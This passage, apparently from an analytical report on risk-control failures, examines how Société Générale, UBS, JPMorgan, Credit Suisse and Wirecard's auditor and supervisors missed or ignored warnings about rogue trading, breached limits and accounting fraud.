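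Combining alerts would also have cast suspicion on innocent people. After the discovery, the inspectors searched the bank's trading businesses for Kerviel's techniques and for warning signs such as untaken holidays and unusual profits. They examined 315 employees more closely and found that none had used his methods. The inspectors used broad criteria, and a routine system could be narrower. Even so, combining alerts would mostly have shown the bank where to look, and someone would still have had to verify the trades with an outside party.

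### The questions from Eurex

Outsiders noticed Kerviel's trading as well. In November 2007 Eurex, the derivatives exchange where he traded German index futures, sent Société Générale two letters about his activity. In one of its questions, Eurex mentioned purchases of 6,000 contracts within two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion, which was more than nine times his desk's net limit.

The compliance department obtained Kerviel's explanations and sent them to his manager, relying on the manager to verify them. The manager did not react, and he said later that he trusted his traders to answer such questions. Nobody above him in the trading hierarchy knew about the letters.

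Some details made the matter look smaller than it was. Eurex had not asked about trading volume. It had also misunderstood the direction of the positions, so Kerviel could correctly contradict it. In its second reply, on 10 December, the bank offered a conference call, and Eurex did not respond. A compliance officer could reasonably have taken the silence to mean the exchange was satisfied. But Kerviel's answers had not fully addressed Eurex's questions, and anyone who asked why a turbo warrant trader needed €1.2 billion of futures in two hours would have struggled to find a legitimate reason.

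The bank's brokerage subsidiary, Fimat, was meanwhile investigating the rapid growth in income at a desk Kerviel used. Its investigators suggested contacting Société Générale about the increase in trading. Fimat's management thought it was too early to do so, and the investigation was unfinished when the bank discovered the fraud.

Stopping him on these occasions would have cost the bank the least. Kerviel was closing his index positions during November and December and had none left on 31 December. An inquiry that uncovered his methods then would have found a large hidden profit and prevented the bet that lost €6.4 billion.

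### The query that exposed him

At the end of 2007 Kerviel was hiding his profit behind eight false forwards, which are privately agreed versions of futures contracts. The counterparty was ClickOptions, a company in the same group as the bank. On 2 January 2008 he asked staff to replace ClickOptions with a small outside broker. The bank's daily report showed counterparty risk only for trades with parties outside the group. On 7 January it showed an exposure to the broker so large that the risk staff suspected an error.

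They passed the alert to a support team on the trading floor. An employee there asked Kerviel about it and later admitted that she had not understood his reply. He cancelled the trades on 9 January, and the exposure disappeared from the report. The risk department closed the matter the next day.

This time a copy of the trades survived because another department had sent them on 8 January, before the cancellation, to the finance staff who calculated the capital that regulators required the bank to hold. Their first results, on 15 January, showed that the eight forwards added about €3 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets, the total on which that requirement is based. The finance staff still had to establish what the bank had owned on 31 December, even though Kerviel could delete trades in January.

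Staff at the bank nearly accepted another false answer. On 16 January, operations staff who had relied on forged documents told colleagues that the paperwork was in order. At a meeting the next day, Kerviel learned that the figure was so high because the bank had no collateral agreement with the broker. He promptly named a different counterparty, which cut the figure to about €390 million. But several people had told their superiors or colleagues that they could not follow his explanations, and the finance staff asked him for a signed contract or other formal proof.

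On 18 January, managers on the trading side learned of the problem. One of them, surprised by the size of the trades and the use of a small broker, questioned Kerviel in person. Kerviel produced another forged e-mail. That evening a manager proposed telephoning the supposed counterparty, and the call on Saturday 19 January showed that the trade did not exist. The bank found the €49 billion position the next day, thirteen days after the first alert about these trades. Kerviel had been free to trade for most of that time.

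### Weaknesses the bank already knew about

PwC found that before the fraud came to light, Société Générale's General Inspection department had identified some of the weaknesses Kerviel exploited, and that the bank had been slow to correct them. The audit function had reported part of the problem, and again the failure was in acting on the report.

French officials made similar criticisms. Six days after the loss became public, AP's *Societe Generale CEO holds job* (2008) reported that the governor of the Bank of France said Société Générale had not always followed up warnings properly. Accountancy Age's *French minister blames control failures at SocGen* reported that Christine Lagarde, the finance minister, told a parliamentary committee that some internal controls had not worked, and that those that did work had not always led to appropriate changes. In July 2008 the Banking Commission,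 then the French bank supervisor, reprimanded Société Générale and fined it €4 million, less than a thousandth of the loss. The Commission found serious weaknesses in internal control, especially in managers' oversight, that the bank had left uncorrected through 2007.

The bank introduced limits on the gross size of positions, checks on cancelled trades and tighter confirmation of trades with distant start dates. It also set up a department to oversee the security of trading across all the units involved. Société Générale put the cost of the programme at more than €100 million over two years, and nearly 200 people were working on it.

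### UBS, 2011: a lesson read and repeated

In September 2011 the Swiss bank UBS discovered that Kweku Adoboli, a trader on its exchange-traded funds desk in London, had lost $2.3 billion, mostly on index futures. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) fined UBS £29.7 million. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) describes methods much like Kerviel's, including false offsetting trades, vague internal counterparties and delayed settlement dates. The FSA had published guidance on the Kerviel case in March 2008, and that July UBS's risk staff used it to review their own bank. They found that reports on cancelled and amended trades were ineffective and that control staff did not challenge traders enough, and they suggested a separate review of the exchange-traded funds business. The FSA was satisfied with UBS's plans to fix the weaknesses. By December 2010 unauthorised trading had gone on for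 two years, on a smaller scale. That month a follow-up review concluded that the bank had dealt with the weaknesses, and that the separate review was unnecessary because internal audit had recently covered the desk.

The bank's main repair was a computer system that alerted supervisors to unusual trades. Its reports on cancelled, amended and late fund trades went to someone who no longer supervised the desk. The equivalent report for futures did not work until 26 August 2011, and then it went only to the desk's own traders. Internal audit had come close to catching these faults in June 2010, when it reported that supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed. But it rated the problem a medium risk, so the board's committees did not hear of it and the auditors could close it on documentary evidence, without testing the repair. Managers did not ask why the desk's revenue had risen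 from $9 million in all of 2010 to $52 million in the second quarter of 2011. In August a junior member of the finance staff accepted $1.6 billion of adjustments that Adoboli had requested to his reported profits and losses. The case shows that a bank can identify the right weaknesses and still install a repair that doesn't work. It can't show that the 2008 guidance was useless, since a bank that applied it well would have had no such loss for the FSA to investigate.

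## JPMorgan, 2012, and Credit Suisse, 2021: risk limits that did not bind

Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli hid their positions because they expected their banks to stop them if anyone found out. In two other cases, risk staff could see that a position had exceeded its limits, and the bank still let it grow. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives that it built up mostly in early 2012. Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when its client Archegos could not pay what it owed.

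Both cases involved deception. JPMorgan's traders valued their positions too favorably, which understated the losses, and Archegos lied to its banks about its holdings elsewhere. But for months, risk staff at both banks had figures showing that the positions were over their limits.

### How JPMorgan's position grew

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the deposits that the bank had not lent out. A small CIO team in London also ran a synthetic credit portfolio, made up of contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank described the portfolio as protection against a downturn.

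The two fullest accounts of the loss, both from 2013, are a report by a task force of the bank's own managers and *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, questioned the task force's independence, noting that its view of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched Dimon's own conclusions about himself. That is a reason for caution about how the task force distributed the blame, but less so about its findings on the limits and the risk model, where the Senate's account is at least as critical.

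In late 2011, executives wanted the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which would reduce the capital the bank had to hold. The traders could have sold part of the portfolio, but they estimated that this would cost around $500 million. Instead they bought contracts that were supposed to offset the ones they already had. The two sets of contracts didn't move together as the traders had expected. The purchases also made the portfolio larger, and the net amount of debt it covered rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. Other traders nicknamed one member of the team, Bruno Iksil, the "London Whale" because his trades were so large.

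### A new model halves the reported risk

One of the CIO's main limits was on value at risk (VaR), which at JPMorgan was an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the CIO's VaR exceeded its $95 million limit and helped push the whole bank's VaR above a separate limit of $125 million. Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million. According to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the bank raised the limit because it expected a new model to produce a lower figure.

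*JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019) reports that the CIO switched to this model on 30 January. The Senate investigators found that the CIO's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The CIO went from 39% over its VaR limit to 31% under it without selling anything.

The CIO's staff argued that the old model overstated the risk. That can be a good reason to replace a model, because one that is too cautious can force a bank to sell sound positions. But the CIO had an obvious interest in a lower estimate, so the bank needed a sceptical reviewer. The man who built the new model worked for the CIO and had not designed a VaR model before. The CIO pressed the separate group reviewing the model for a quick decision, and the group approved it after limited testing against past results. The task force found that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets and that staff copied data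 between them by hand.

### Dividing by the sum instead of the average

Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that a formula error in one of these spreadsheets lowered the VaR. According to the task force's description, quoted by the spreadsheet podcast Dear Analyst, the error affected the calculation of daily relative changes in hazard rates, which are the default rates implied by market prices. The model was supposed to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide the result by their average, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum.

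The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every calculated change. The table shows this with invented hazard rates, in hundredths of a percentage point.

| Old rate | New rate | Difference | Divided by the average | Divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 10 | 10 ÷ 105 = 9.5% | 10 ÷ 210 = 4.8% |
| 110 | 99 | −11 | −11 ÷ 104.5 = −10.5% | −11 ÷ 209 = −5.3% |
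| 99 | 102 | 3 | 3 ÷ 100.5 = 3.0% | 3 ÷ 201 = 1.5% |

A VaR model uses the size of past changes to estimate how much a portfolio could lose. Suppose a portfolio loses $10 million for every 1% rise in the hazard rate, and the model treats the first row as a typical bad day. The model should estimate a loss of $95 million, but with the error it estimates $48 million.

The task force thought the error in this formula had probably halved the measured volatility, but it could not say how much this lowered JPMorgan's VaR or when the error had entered the calculation. The new model also differed from the old one in other ways that could have affected the VaR.

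JPMorgan went back to the old model in May 2012 and then corrected the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013) reports that by April 2013 the bank was using at least its fourth model for these positions since January 2012.

A bank that exceeds a risk limit can comply by reducing the risk, raising the limit or changing how it measures the risk, but only reducing the risk makes a large loss less likely. JPMorgan raised the limit and changed the measurement within a few weeks. Changing the measurement is harder for outsiders to notice, because the report then shows no breach. Silicon Valley Bank also made a measured risk look smaller by changing its interest-rate assumptions before it failed in 2023.

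### More than 330 breaches

The new model did not lower the CIO's other measures of risk. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's limits and advisory thresholds from January through April 2012, an average of about four each trading day. Many of these were presumably the same limits remaining breached from one day to the next. About half came in April, after the position had become public.

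The bank mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. One measure, CS01, estimated how much the portfolio would gain or lose if the extra interest lenders demand for default risk moved by 0.01 percentage points. The portfolio was 100% over its CS01 limit in January, 270% over in early February and more than 1,000% over by mid-April. CIO staff argued that CS01 was a poor measure for a portfolio with offsetting positions and planned to replace it.

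They had a point, because CS01 adds together contracts that may behave quite differently. A market movement can also put a desk over its limit without any new trade, and being forced to sell immediately could turn a harmless breach into a real loss, so a bank may reasonably let senior staff approve an exception for a few days. But an exception with no expiry date has the same effect as raising the limit, and the CIO's staff kept trading while they debated whether the measure was any good.

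One limit did eventually have an effect. According to Metrick, Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, learned on 23 March that the portfolio had breached a limit on how much it could lose if credit spreads widened by 10%, and she ordered the team to stop trading. By then the position was too large to sell quickly without moving the price. JPMorgan's internal reports showed losses of only about $720 million on the portfolio for the first quarter. Even with the roughly $660 million added later, when the bank corrected the traders' valuations, most of the $6.2 billion loss came after Drew's order.

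Those valuations had also passed a unit in the CIO that was supposed to check the traders' prices against independent ones. The unit was tiny and gave the traders a lot of latitude. The SEC, the American securities regulator, found that the full first-quarter losses went undetected partly because this control was ineffective. Accurate prices in February or March might have alarmed Drew sooner, but they were not needed to see that the portfolio was over its limits.

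### What the bank's supervisor received

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervised JPMorgan's main bank, had examiners working there full-time. The Senate investigators blamed both the bank and the OCC for what the examiners missed.

JPMorgan's regular reports to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gave no separate results for the synthetic credit portfolio, although it had existed for about five years. In early 2012, as the losses grew, the bank's Chief Investment Office stopped sending some of its usual monthly reports. The OCC did not ask about the missing reports until after the press had written about the London Whale in April. The bank's first answers to the examiners' questions were then incomplete and too reassuring.

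But the OCC had also received useful evidence. The bank's routine risk reports showed the VaR breaches in January, the temporary increase in the limit and the sharp fall in VaR when the model changed. An examiner who connected these facts could have asked what the CIO had sold, and learned that it had sold nothing, but nobody asked. The examiners received many reports, and they had reason to think the CIO was low-risk because its main job was to invest in safe securities.

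The OCC had already told the CIO, in a supervisory finding in December 2010, to document its investment policies and decisions better. The Senate report found that the bank did not do so and that the OCC did not follow up. In 2009 a team of examiners at the Federal Reserve, which supervised the parent company, had recommended a full examination of the CIO. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that the examination never took place.

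JPMorgan therefore failed mainly at the last of the five steps, since people who could have cut the position knew it was over its limits. The OCC failed at an earlier step, because its examiners had some of the signals but did not recognise what they meant.

### Archegos and the $20 million limit

Archegos managed the personal fortune of Bill Hwang, a New York investor. The main account of Credit Suisse's dealings with Archegos is the report by Paul, Weiss (2021), a law firm hired by a committee of the bank's directors. Its lawyers held more than 80 interviews over three months, and Moharkan (2021), in *What does Credit Suisse investigation into Archegos fiasco reveal?*, says they drew on more than 10 million documents and other data.

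Archegos used total return swaps to bet on the shares of a few companies. In such a swap, the bank buys the shares and passes the gains and losses to the client. If the price falls and the client can't pay, the bank takes the loss. To protect itself, the bank asks the client for collateral, called margin.

In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to let Archegos post margin of only 7.5% on its swaps, much less than before. This margin was also static, meaning the bank fixed it in dollars at the start of each trade, so it covered a smaller share of the position as the shares rose. For example, a client might post $7.5 million for a swap on $100 million of shares. If the shares double to $200 million, the bank pays the client the $100 million gain, and the deposit now covers only 3.75% of the position. If the price then falls by 20%, the client owes the bank $40 million. If the client has spent its gain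 on other bets and cannot pay, the bank loses $32.5 million even after keeping the deposit.

As the shares Archegos had bet on rose, it used the gains to place more bets. By September 2020, the margin on its swaps at Credit Suisse had shrunk to about 6% of their value.

Credit Suisse's systems showed the growing danger from Archegos. The bank limited each client's potential exposure, an estimate of how much the client could owe it beyond the collateral after a bad market movement. By the late summer of 2020, Archegos's potential exposure was more than $500 million, about 25 times its $20 million limit. Archegos also exceeded a separate limit of $250 million on the bank's estimated loss in a market crash. Staff dealt with one such breach by moving the swaps to another company in the group with a higher limit, which, as at JPMorgan, ended the breach without reducing the risk.

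Credit Suisse had already taken a smaller loss of this kind, about $214 million, when another fund, Malachite, defaulted in March 2020. In response, the bank set up a committee of senior business and risk managers to watch its riskiest clients.

### A committee without a deadline

The committee discussed Archegos on 8 September 2020. It wanted the client to post more margin and to accept dynamic margin, which rises when a portfolio becomes larger or more concentrated. But it set no firm deadline for Archegos to agree, and it did not formally discuss the client again for six months. In the meantime, Archegos's positions with the bank roughly doubled in value, to more than $20 billion.

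In late February 2021, Credit Suisse staff finally sent Archegos a proposal for dynamic margin that would have required it to deposit about $1.3 billion more. Archegos said it had not had time to look at the proposal, and later cancelled calls to discuss it. The committee discussed the matter again on 8 March, 17 days before Archegos defaulted. While the bank waited for an answer, it let Archegos add more than $1 billion of new positions, although at higher margins.

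Credit Suisse also paid Archegos $2.4 billion in the two weeks before the default, after Archegos asked to withdraw gains on its positions. These payments equalled 44% of the bank's eventual loss. Employees assumed that the contract obliged them to pay. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, found no sign that the bank had considered refusing, or holding back the money until Archegos posted more collateral, according to finews.asia. How much the bank could have kept is unclear, because a refusal might have broken the contract or caused Archegos to default earlier. But an earlier default, while share prices were still high, would almost certainly have cost less.

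Share prices fell sharply in the last week of March, and Paul, Weiss' *Credit Suisse Publishes Independent Review of Archegos Losses* dates the default to 25 March. On a call that day, Archegos told its banks that it had about $120 billion of positions supported by $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money. Credit Suisse had not known the total, and a New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024. But Archegos told its other banks the same lies, and most of them lost far less. Morgan Stanley lost $911 million, and Deutsche Bank had no significant loss. Some of the difference was due to how quickly each bank sold its shares after the default, so comparing the losses is an imperfect test of the banks' risk controls.

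### The people who should have objected

Two groups at Credit Suisse were supposed to limit the risk from Archegos. The first-line group worked inside prime services, the business that served hedge funds. The second-line group, the credit risk department, reported to the bank's chief risk officer. Paul, Weiss found that both had failed to control the limit breaches.

Inexperience was part of the problem. The business's risk unit had lost its experienced head, and Credit Suisse replaced him with a salesman who had managed the Archegos relationship. Cost-cutting had also left fewer senior people in both groups, so relatively junior staff had to press an important client for money. After the loss, the bank was in such a hurry to rebuild that it rehired former risk staff on inflated salaries, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Catchpole (2021) in *Analysis Of The Week*.

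Nobody senior was clearly in charge either. Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse's Archegos disaster* describes two co-heads who each believed the other ran the business, and a bank more afraid of losing the client than of the risks he brought. Hetzner (2021) reported in *Credit Suisse report into $5.5 billion Archegos loss* that the top executives did not know about the exposure until Archegos collapsed, so escalation failed above the committee. Senior managers on the committee knew enough to want more margin but did not treat the matter as urgent.

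The review found no fraud or illegal conduct by the bank's staff (Reuters, in Lincoln Daily News, *Credit Suisse's Archegos post mortem slams management*, 2021). The review also found that Credit Suisse's systems had identified the risks, but that the prime services business had "systematically ignored" them (Bloomberg, *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*). Better measurement would have helped little, because the existing measurements already showed an exposure many times the limit.

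### What the authorities concluded

Regulators in Britain, the United States and Switzerland announced their findings together in July 2023, more than two years after the default. By then UBS had taken over Credit Suisse, so it had to pay the fines.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, was involved because Credit Suisse had booked all its swaps with Archegos in two British subsidiaries, though staff elsewhere in the group managed the client. The subsidiaries bore about $5.1 billion of the loss, according to Financial Reporter's *PRA fines Credit Suisse record £87m*. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) found that the two companies had breached its rules on skill, prudence and risk management. They had not properly overseen risks that others placed on their books, and they had not reduced the Archegos risk when it would have been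 prudent. The fine was £87 million after a 30% discount for settling, according to the Bank of England.

The Federal Reserve (2023) fined UBS $268.5 million and said that Credit Suisse had failed to manage the risk adequately "despite repeated warnings". FINMA concluded in *Archegos* (2023) that Credit Suisse had seriously and systematically violated financial market law. FINMA cannot impose fines, so it ordered corrective measures at UBS and opened proceedings against a former Credit Suisse manager.

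These findings support the account by Paul, Weiss, but they are little evidence of whether supervisors could have acted earlier. Archegos's swaps did not have to appear in public filings, and no single supervisor routinely saw everything Archegos owed to all its banks. But regulators did have some information about Credit Suisse. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, points out that American rules required the bank's swap subsidiaries to file quarterly risk reports, which each subsidiary's governing body or chief executive had to review first. The chief executive of both British subsidiaries was also the group's finance director, and the article argues that he might have raised Archegos's repeated breaches if he had reviewed the reports.

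In its December 2023 account of Credit Suisse's decline, FINMA counted 382 matters that it had told the bank to correct between 2018 and 2022. It rated 113 of them as high or critical risks. The count isn't evidence that anyone at FINMA knew about Archegos, but it does show that the bank could accumulate serious findings for years and remain badly controlled.

### Who could have forced a reduction

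JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had the weaker reporting structure. Until early 2012, its senior risk officer in practice answered to Drew, whose business he was supposed to check. The unit's new chief risk officer started that January and was still learning the job while the position tripled. The task force found that some of the unit's risk managers did not feel independent enough to ask hard questions or take their concerns to the bank's central risk department. Drew could order the position reduced, as could Dimon and the central risk department above her. Her own risk staff could object, but Drew finally stopped the trading herself.

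Credit Suisse's second line reported to a chief risk officer outside the business, as textbooks recommend, but the bank still did not enforce the limit. An independent reporting line protects staff who are willing to object but doesn't make them willing, and Credit Suisse's credit risk staff mostly relied on the business to persuade Archegos. The bank could not easily make Archegos deposit more money under the existing swaps without a dispute, but it could have refused new trades at any time without anyone's agreement.

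At JPMorgan, cutting the position in January meant accepting a certain loss of about $500 million, and whoever insisted on it would have had to explain the loss to executives who had been told that the portfolio protected the bank. At Credit Suisse, enforcing the limits risked losing a client who had brought in only about $16 million of revenue in 2020. Covering the $5.5 billion loss would have taken more than 340 years of that revenue. The revenue was far too small to justify the risk to the bank, but the people in prime services would have lost it at once, and a default seemed unlikely.

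Both banks punished people afterwards. Credit Suisse penalised 23 employees, removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) records that the board halved Dimon's pay for 2012, to $11.5 million, and that the bank took back as much pay as it could from those most directly involved. Such penalties give risk managers more reason to speak up in future, but speaking up means an immediate argument with a colleague, while any penalty for staying silent may be years away.

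JPMorgan's board also decided that its risk committee must approve any hiring or firing of the chief risk officer, and it recommended adding people with risk expertise to internal audit. The approval rule helps protect the chief risk officer from a chief executive who wants fewer objections. It does less for a risk manager several levels down, whose objection can be overruled by any manager above. In 2020, for example, Greensill, a finance company that later collapsed, asked Credit Suisse for a bridge loan. The responsible risk manager identified several problems with Greensill's business model, and the internal recommendation was to refuse, but a senior manager overruled it, as finews.asia's *Finma* reports.

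## Wirecard, 2020: an auditor and a supervisor that trusted the firm

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported false figures, whereas JPMorgan's and Credit Suisse's own figures had shown that the banks' positions were too large. On 22 June 2020 Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash in trustee accounts probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency three days later. About 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*.

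Journalists, short sellers and a company lawyer had been raising doubts about Wirecard for years. The accounting firm EY still approved Wirecard's accounts, and BaFin, the German financial supervisor, took action against some of the critics. *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, is the most detailed account of the supervision, but it covers only the supervision of company accounts. ESMA had itself approved one of BaFin's most disputed decisions, a ban on short selling. A Bundestag committee of inquiry with a wider scope reported in June 2021.

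### Profits that never reached the bank

Wirecard was an acquirer, a company that collects customers' card payments through the Visa or Mastercard network and passes the money to merchants, minus a fee. Acquirers need a licence, and Wirecard's was valid only in Europe. It said that elsewhere it worked through partner companies, the three largest of them in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. Wirecard booked the merchants' entire fees as its own revenue and the partners' share as a cost.

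A company that invents sales has to explain where the money went. Wirecard said that trustees held its cash as security for its promise to cover partners' losses, for example on cancelled payments. Suppose a company falsely reports €100 million of fees and €70 million of costs each year. The €30 million profit should appear in its bank account. If the company says a trustee holds the money, it needs only a document showing that the trustee's balance has risen by €30 million. After five years the document has to show €150 million, but it is no harder to forge.

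Wirecard's reported revenue grew from €272 million in 2010 to €2 billion in 2018, the year it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies. According to internal documents obtained by the Financial Times, the three partners accounted for 95% of its 2016 operating profit before interest, tax and depreciation, so if their business was fictitious, Wirecard made hardly any profit that year.

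### How EY checked the cash

An auditor normally confirms a bank balance by writing to the bank, using contact details obtained independently. The client authorises the request, but the bank replies directly to the auditor. A dishonest client can forge a bank statement on its own, but it needs an accomplice at the bank to forge a direct reply. If a trustee holds the account, the trustee can say whom it holds the money for, but the auditor still needs the bank to confirm that the money is there.

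The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for three years EY had not checked directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. Coopers & Lybrand had made a similar mistake at Barings when it accepted a faxed confirmation from Leeson without contacting the broker.

Asking the banks directly would probably have exposed the fraud, even though it was, as EY said, elaborate and sophisticated and involved people around the world. An auditor can't be expected to see through every forgery, but auditors confirm balances directly with banks because clients can forge documents. During the audit of the 2019 accounts, the banks named in the documents said that the confirmations were forged.

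The Bundestag committee appointed a special investigator to study the audits. He concluded that Wirecard had disclosed so little about its Asian business that it may have violated international reporting standards, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. The committee's final report also heavily criticised EY. The Daily Herald quoted committee member Cansel Kiziltepe as saying that EY "could and should have noticed the accounting fraud".

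### Five years of warnings

The table lists the main public and private warnings alongside what the authorities did. FREP, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, was a private body that examined listed companies' accounts under German law.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | The Financial Times begins a series of blog articles questioning Wirecard's accounts | FREP has already selected the 2014 accounts for a routine examination |
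| February 2016 | Zatarra, a research group, alleges fraud and money laundering | BaFin investigates short sellers for market manipulation and later sends FREP a press article on the allegations |
| September 2016 | An informant tells FREP that the partner business's accounts don't add up | FREP finishes its examination in December and finds no error |
| February 2017 | Manager Magazin, a German business magazine, questions the accounts | BaFin asks FREP about the article; FREP answers that it has already considered the allegations |
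| January and February 2019 | The Financial Times reports forged contracts in Singapore | BaFin investigates possible market manipulation, asks FREP for an examination and bans short selling |
| March and April 2019 | The Financial Times questions the partners' sales | BaFin files a criminal complaint against two journalists and several traders |
| October 2019 | The Financial Times publishes internal documents about the partners' customers | FREP widens its examination but decides to wait for a special audit |
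| April 2020 | The special audit cannot verify the trustee balances | BaFin asks FREP for another examination and in June files a complaint against Wirecard |

The Singapore articles began with a warning inside the company. In 2018 a colleague told Pav Gill, Wirecard's senior lawyer for Asia, about suspected sham contracts. Gill brought in a Singapore law firm, Rajah & Tann, which found evidence of forgery. By his account, headquarters then let Jan Marsalek, the executive whose business was under suspicion, take control of the inquiry, and Wirecard forced Gill out. His documents reached the Financial Times. Someone in a control function had recognized the problem and escalated it, but the warning ended up with a person who had a strong motive to suppress it. In March 2019 Wirecard announced that the inquiry was complete and that its findings affected 2017 revenue by only €1.5 million, about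 0.1% of the total.

Some of the later reporting involved fairly simple checks. Financial Times journalists visited the partners' offices in Dubai and the Philippines and found that they were tiny or did not exist. They also looked into 34 customers listed for the Dubai partner. Eight had gone out of business by the time of the payments attributed to them, and another 15 said they had never heard of the partner. The remaining 11 might have been genuine.

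Wirecard responded to the October 2019 articles by hiring the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit. KPMG could trace only €85 million of payments from two of the partners into Wirecard's own bank. It asked for the trustees' bank statements to verify a balance of €1 billion, and Wirecard could not produce them. BaFin later explained, in a statement quoted by ESMA, that the report "contained red flags" but might still have described bad bookkeeping rather than fraud. That might have been a fair reading for a smaller sum, but a company that can't produce a bank statement for €1 billion after a six-month audit has a serious problem even if no one is stealing. Wirecard nevertheless told investors that KPMG had found nothing incriminating.

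### The ban and the criminal complaint

Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back at a lower price. This gives them a reason to look for fraud, but they can also profit from spreading false rumours. BaFin therefore had some reason to check whether traders had known about the Financial Times articles in advance, and it could check the articles' claims at the same time.

On 18 February 2019 BaFin banned short selling of Wirecard shares for two months, and on 10 April it filed a complaint with the Munich prosecutors against journalists who had reported on the company. Investors could easily take the ban as a sign that BaFin believed Wirecard. The ban also stopped new short sales by the people with the strongest financial reason to investigate the company, and the complaint gave other journalists a reason not to investigate it. The prosecutors dropped the case against the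 journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

Three days before the ban, BaFin responded to the allegations against Wirecard by asking FREP to examine the company's accounts for the first half of 2018. The law gave BaFin much stronger powers to investigate Wirecard's critics than to check their claims. In a market manipulation case, it could demand information from anyone, summon witnesses and search premises. BaFin argued, with support from a law professor's opinion, that it could not use those powers to examine a company's accounts.

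This explains part of the imbalance but perhaps not all of it. When BaFin finally reported Wirecard to prosecutors over the missing money, it described the false accounts as possible market manipulation too, which suggests it could have used its stronger powers against the company earlier. The investors' association BETTER FINANCE (2020) complained that ESMA had not examined how BaFin handled the newspaper's warnings. This is partly right. ESMA did not assess the ban or the criminal complaint, but it did criticise BaFin and FREP for overlooking press reports when choosing which accounts to examine.

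### An examiner that needed the company's consent

FREP had around 13 to 15 examiners for 548 companies. One examiner did most of the work on the Wirecard case, which was FREP's normal practice. ESMA nevertheless judged its staffing adequate for ordinary work. The larger weakness was that companies took part voluntarily. FREP could question only the people the company named and needed the company's consent to speak to the auditor. Its confidentiality rules also kept it from contacting customers or banks, so it could not have made the phone calls that the journalists made.

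FREP also assumed that the documents it received were genuine. It said in its defence that it had been set up by law to find accounting errors with the company's cooperation, not frauds run by top managers. It also noted that, according to prosecutors, Wirecard's managers decided on the fraud only in late 2015. The 2014 accounts may therefore have contained much less to find than the later ones.

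But FREP did not examine the accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 at all until the company collapsed. ESMA thought the press allegations should have led to an examination, or at least raised Wirecard's risk rating. FREP kept a pool of companies with raised risk and picked 40% of them at random each year. If Wirecard had been in the pool for three years, and each draw had been independent, the chance of at least one examination would have been

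1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 78%.

An examination would not necessarily have exposed the fraud, given how little FREP could verify.

BaFin could take over from FREP if it had substantial doubts about the panel's work. Taking over would have let it question Wirecard and EY without the company's consent and ask whether the banks had confirmed the balances. But BaFin received too little information to judge FREP's work, and it did not ask for a progress report on Wirecard until more than 14 months after requesting the examination. It read the reports and had no substantial doubts.

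BaFin and FREP also disagreed about who should deal with fraud. They had discussed this in October 2015 but understood their agreement differently. FREP believed that BaFin could take over a case if it suspected fraud by top managers, because FREP lacked the powers to investigate such fraud, while BaFin believed that FREP remained responsible.

### A technology company with a bank inside it

BaFin supervised Wirecard's German bank but classed the parent mainly as a technology company, so its bank supervisors did not oversee the whole group. The classification also left a gap in money-laundering supervision. According to the law firm CBH, BaFin considered the state of Bavaria, or its district government of Lower Bavaria, responsible for that supervision of the group, but the Bavarian authorities later disputed this. BaFin and Lower Bavaria were still discussing the question in late May 2020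 and had not settled it when Wirecard filed for insolvency.

The gap mattered because there was evidence to examine. BloombergQuint's *German siege mentality blamed for failures in Wirecard scandal* reports that in 2019 Commerzbank, one of Germany's largest banks, presented evidence of more than 300 possible incidents of money laundering. Money laundering checks would not have tested the trustee balances directly, but they might have led someone to ask what the partners did.

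BaFin also had trouble passing information between its departments. The staff responsible for company accounts missed relevant articles, including some that caused sharp falls in Wirecard's share price. In one case, other departments did not pass on a complaint that should have raised suspicions about the accounts.

### Staff trades and national pride

Some members of BaFin's market abuse team traded Wirecard shares or derivatives between 2018 and mid-2020. BaFin said that they were a very small proportion of the staff with access to inside information and that a superior had reviewed every trade. But BaFin kept no up-to-date record of what its employees owned, so it could not fully check for conflicts of interest. ESMA considered the controls seriously deficient, although it did not show that anyone's trades influenced a decision, and none of the staff who supervised accounts traded the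 shares.

BaFin also sent the finance ministry at least 17 reports on Wirecard, some before taking action. ESMA found no evidence that the ministry had interfered, but ESMA never received full records of telephone calls between BaFin and the ministry.

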